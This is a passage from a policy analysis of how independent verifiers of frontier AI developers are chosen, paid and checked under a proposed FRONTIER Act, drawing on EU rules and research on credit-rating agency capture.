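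The EU has set stricter rules for auditors in another technology law, the Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of very large online platforms. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months after it. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and the rules don't stop an individual auditor from joining the platform's staff. But the Act shows that legislators can put such limits in the law itself instead of leaving them to a regulator.

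The table compares these systems. Some entries are inferences, because the texts don't always say who pays.

| System | Who chooses | Who pays | Personnel limits | Who sees the report | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developer | Developer; pay can't depend on results | No financial interest between the firms; staff conflicts disclosed | Developer first, then government; redacted copy for the public | No regular check |
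| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Developer, from licensed bodies | Presumably the developer | Independence from industry, with details left to regulation | Government and developer together; redacted copy for the public | Under Secretary, through licences and repeat assessments |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer; pay can't depend on results | Same as the federal compliance audit | Developer first; redacted copies for the state and the public | No regular check |
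| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No required audit | None | None | Developer publishes its own reports | No required auditor |
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluation (in force) | Commission | Presumably the Commission | Independent of all AI providers | Commission | Commission |
| EU code of practice, outside evaluation (voluntary) | Developer | Usually the developer | Evaluator must be independent and qualified | Developer and AI Office | AI Office, when it reviews the developer's compliance |

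### Would competing verifiers be harder to capture?

The idea of licensed private verifiers predates the FRONTIER Act. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Dean Ball made a related proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), before he joined OpenAI. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives legal protection to the verifier instead of the developer.

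Supporters argue that several competing verifiers are harder to capture than one agency. If a single agency becomes lenient, it is lenient with every company, whereas a government can revoke one verifier's licence and leave the others working. Supporters also say that private verifiers can pay staff more than CAISI can and change their methods faster. Critics expect verifiers to compete for clients by being lenient, because their clients are the companies they check.

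Suppose, for illustration, that each overseer has a 20% chance of being captured and becoming lenient, independently of the others. With a single agency, there is a 20% chance that every developer gets a lenient overseer. With five verifiers, the chance that all five are lenient is only about 0.03%. But a developer that can choose its verifier needs only one lenient one, and the chance that at least one of the five is lenient is 67%. If an agency assigned verifiers at random instead, each developer would have a 20% chance of getting a lenient one. The supporters' argument is much stronger when developers don't choose their verifiers.

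The threat of losing a licence could discourage verifiers from competing in this way, provided that the government can tell which are lenient. Hadfield and Clark want the government to focus on outcomes, which should take less expertise than judging every method. For catastrophic risks, however, there may be no outcomes to judge. If leniency doubled each developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, six developers would still have a 55% chance of getting through five years without one, compared with 74% under strict verifiers. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the verifiers were strict.

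Officials would have to rely on tests instead, which are also weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem. The Under Secretary would also need staff who could spot a poor assessment.

### The lesson of credit ratings

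Credit ratings are the closest test of this dispute, because bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The downgrades don't prove that the agencies were competing to please clients, because the agencies also used poor models and few people expected house prices to fall nationwide.

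In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested the effect of competition more directly by studying corporate bonds during the years when Fitch, the third large agency, was taking business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. One explanation is that agencies have less reason to protect a reputation for accuracy when they expect to earn less from it.

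In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this finding. They argued that Fitch's market share was larger in some industries for reasons that also affected ratings there. After accounting for differences between industries, they found no sign that competition had inflated ratings.

The evidence about who pays is somewhat clearer. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers, and the gap disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging them too.

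Competition may even help when the rival is paid by someone other than the company being assessed. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative after an agency paid by investors began rating the same companies. In AI, a verifier paid by the government, insurers or a public-interest group could assess some of the same models as the developer's own IVO.

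In one respect, IVOs would face more pressure from clients than rating agencies do, because they would depend more on each client. A large rating agency has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. If three IVOs shared six very large developers, each would have about two, and losing one would cost it half of its income from them. The government might also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence if there were only three, because the other two might not have enough staff to take over its work.

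Rating agencies, however, have never had to send a regulator a full report on each client along with the evidence. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward, but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years. This would help a later inspector see what an IVO knew, but would not recover information a developer never recorded.

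In 2010 the Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board, instead of issuers, choose which agencies rate certain complex bonds. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could use regulations to set a cooling-off period for IVO staff, ban pay that depends on results, and limit how much of an IVO's income comes from one developer. Assigning IVOs to developers at random would probably need an amendment, because the bill requires each developer to retain an IVO itself.
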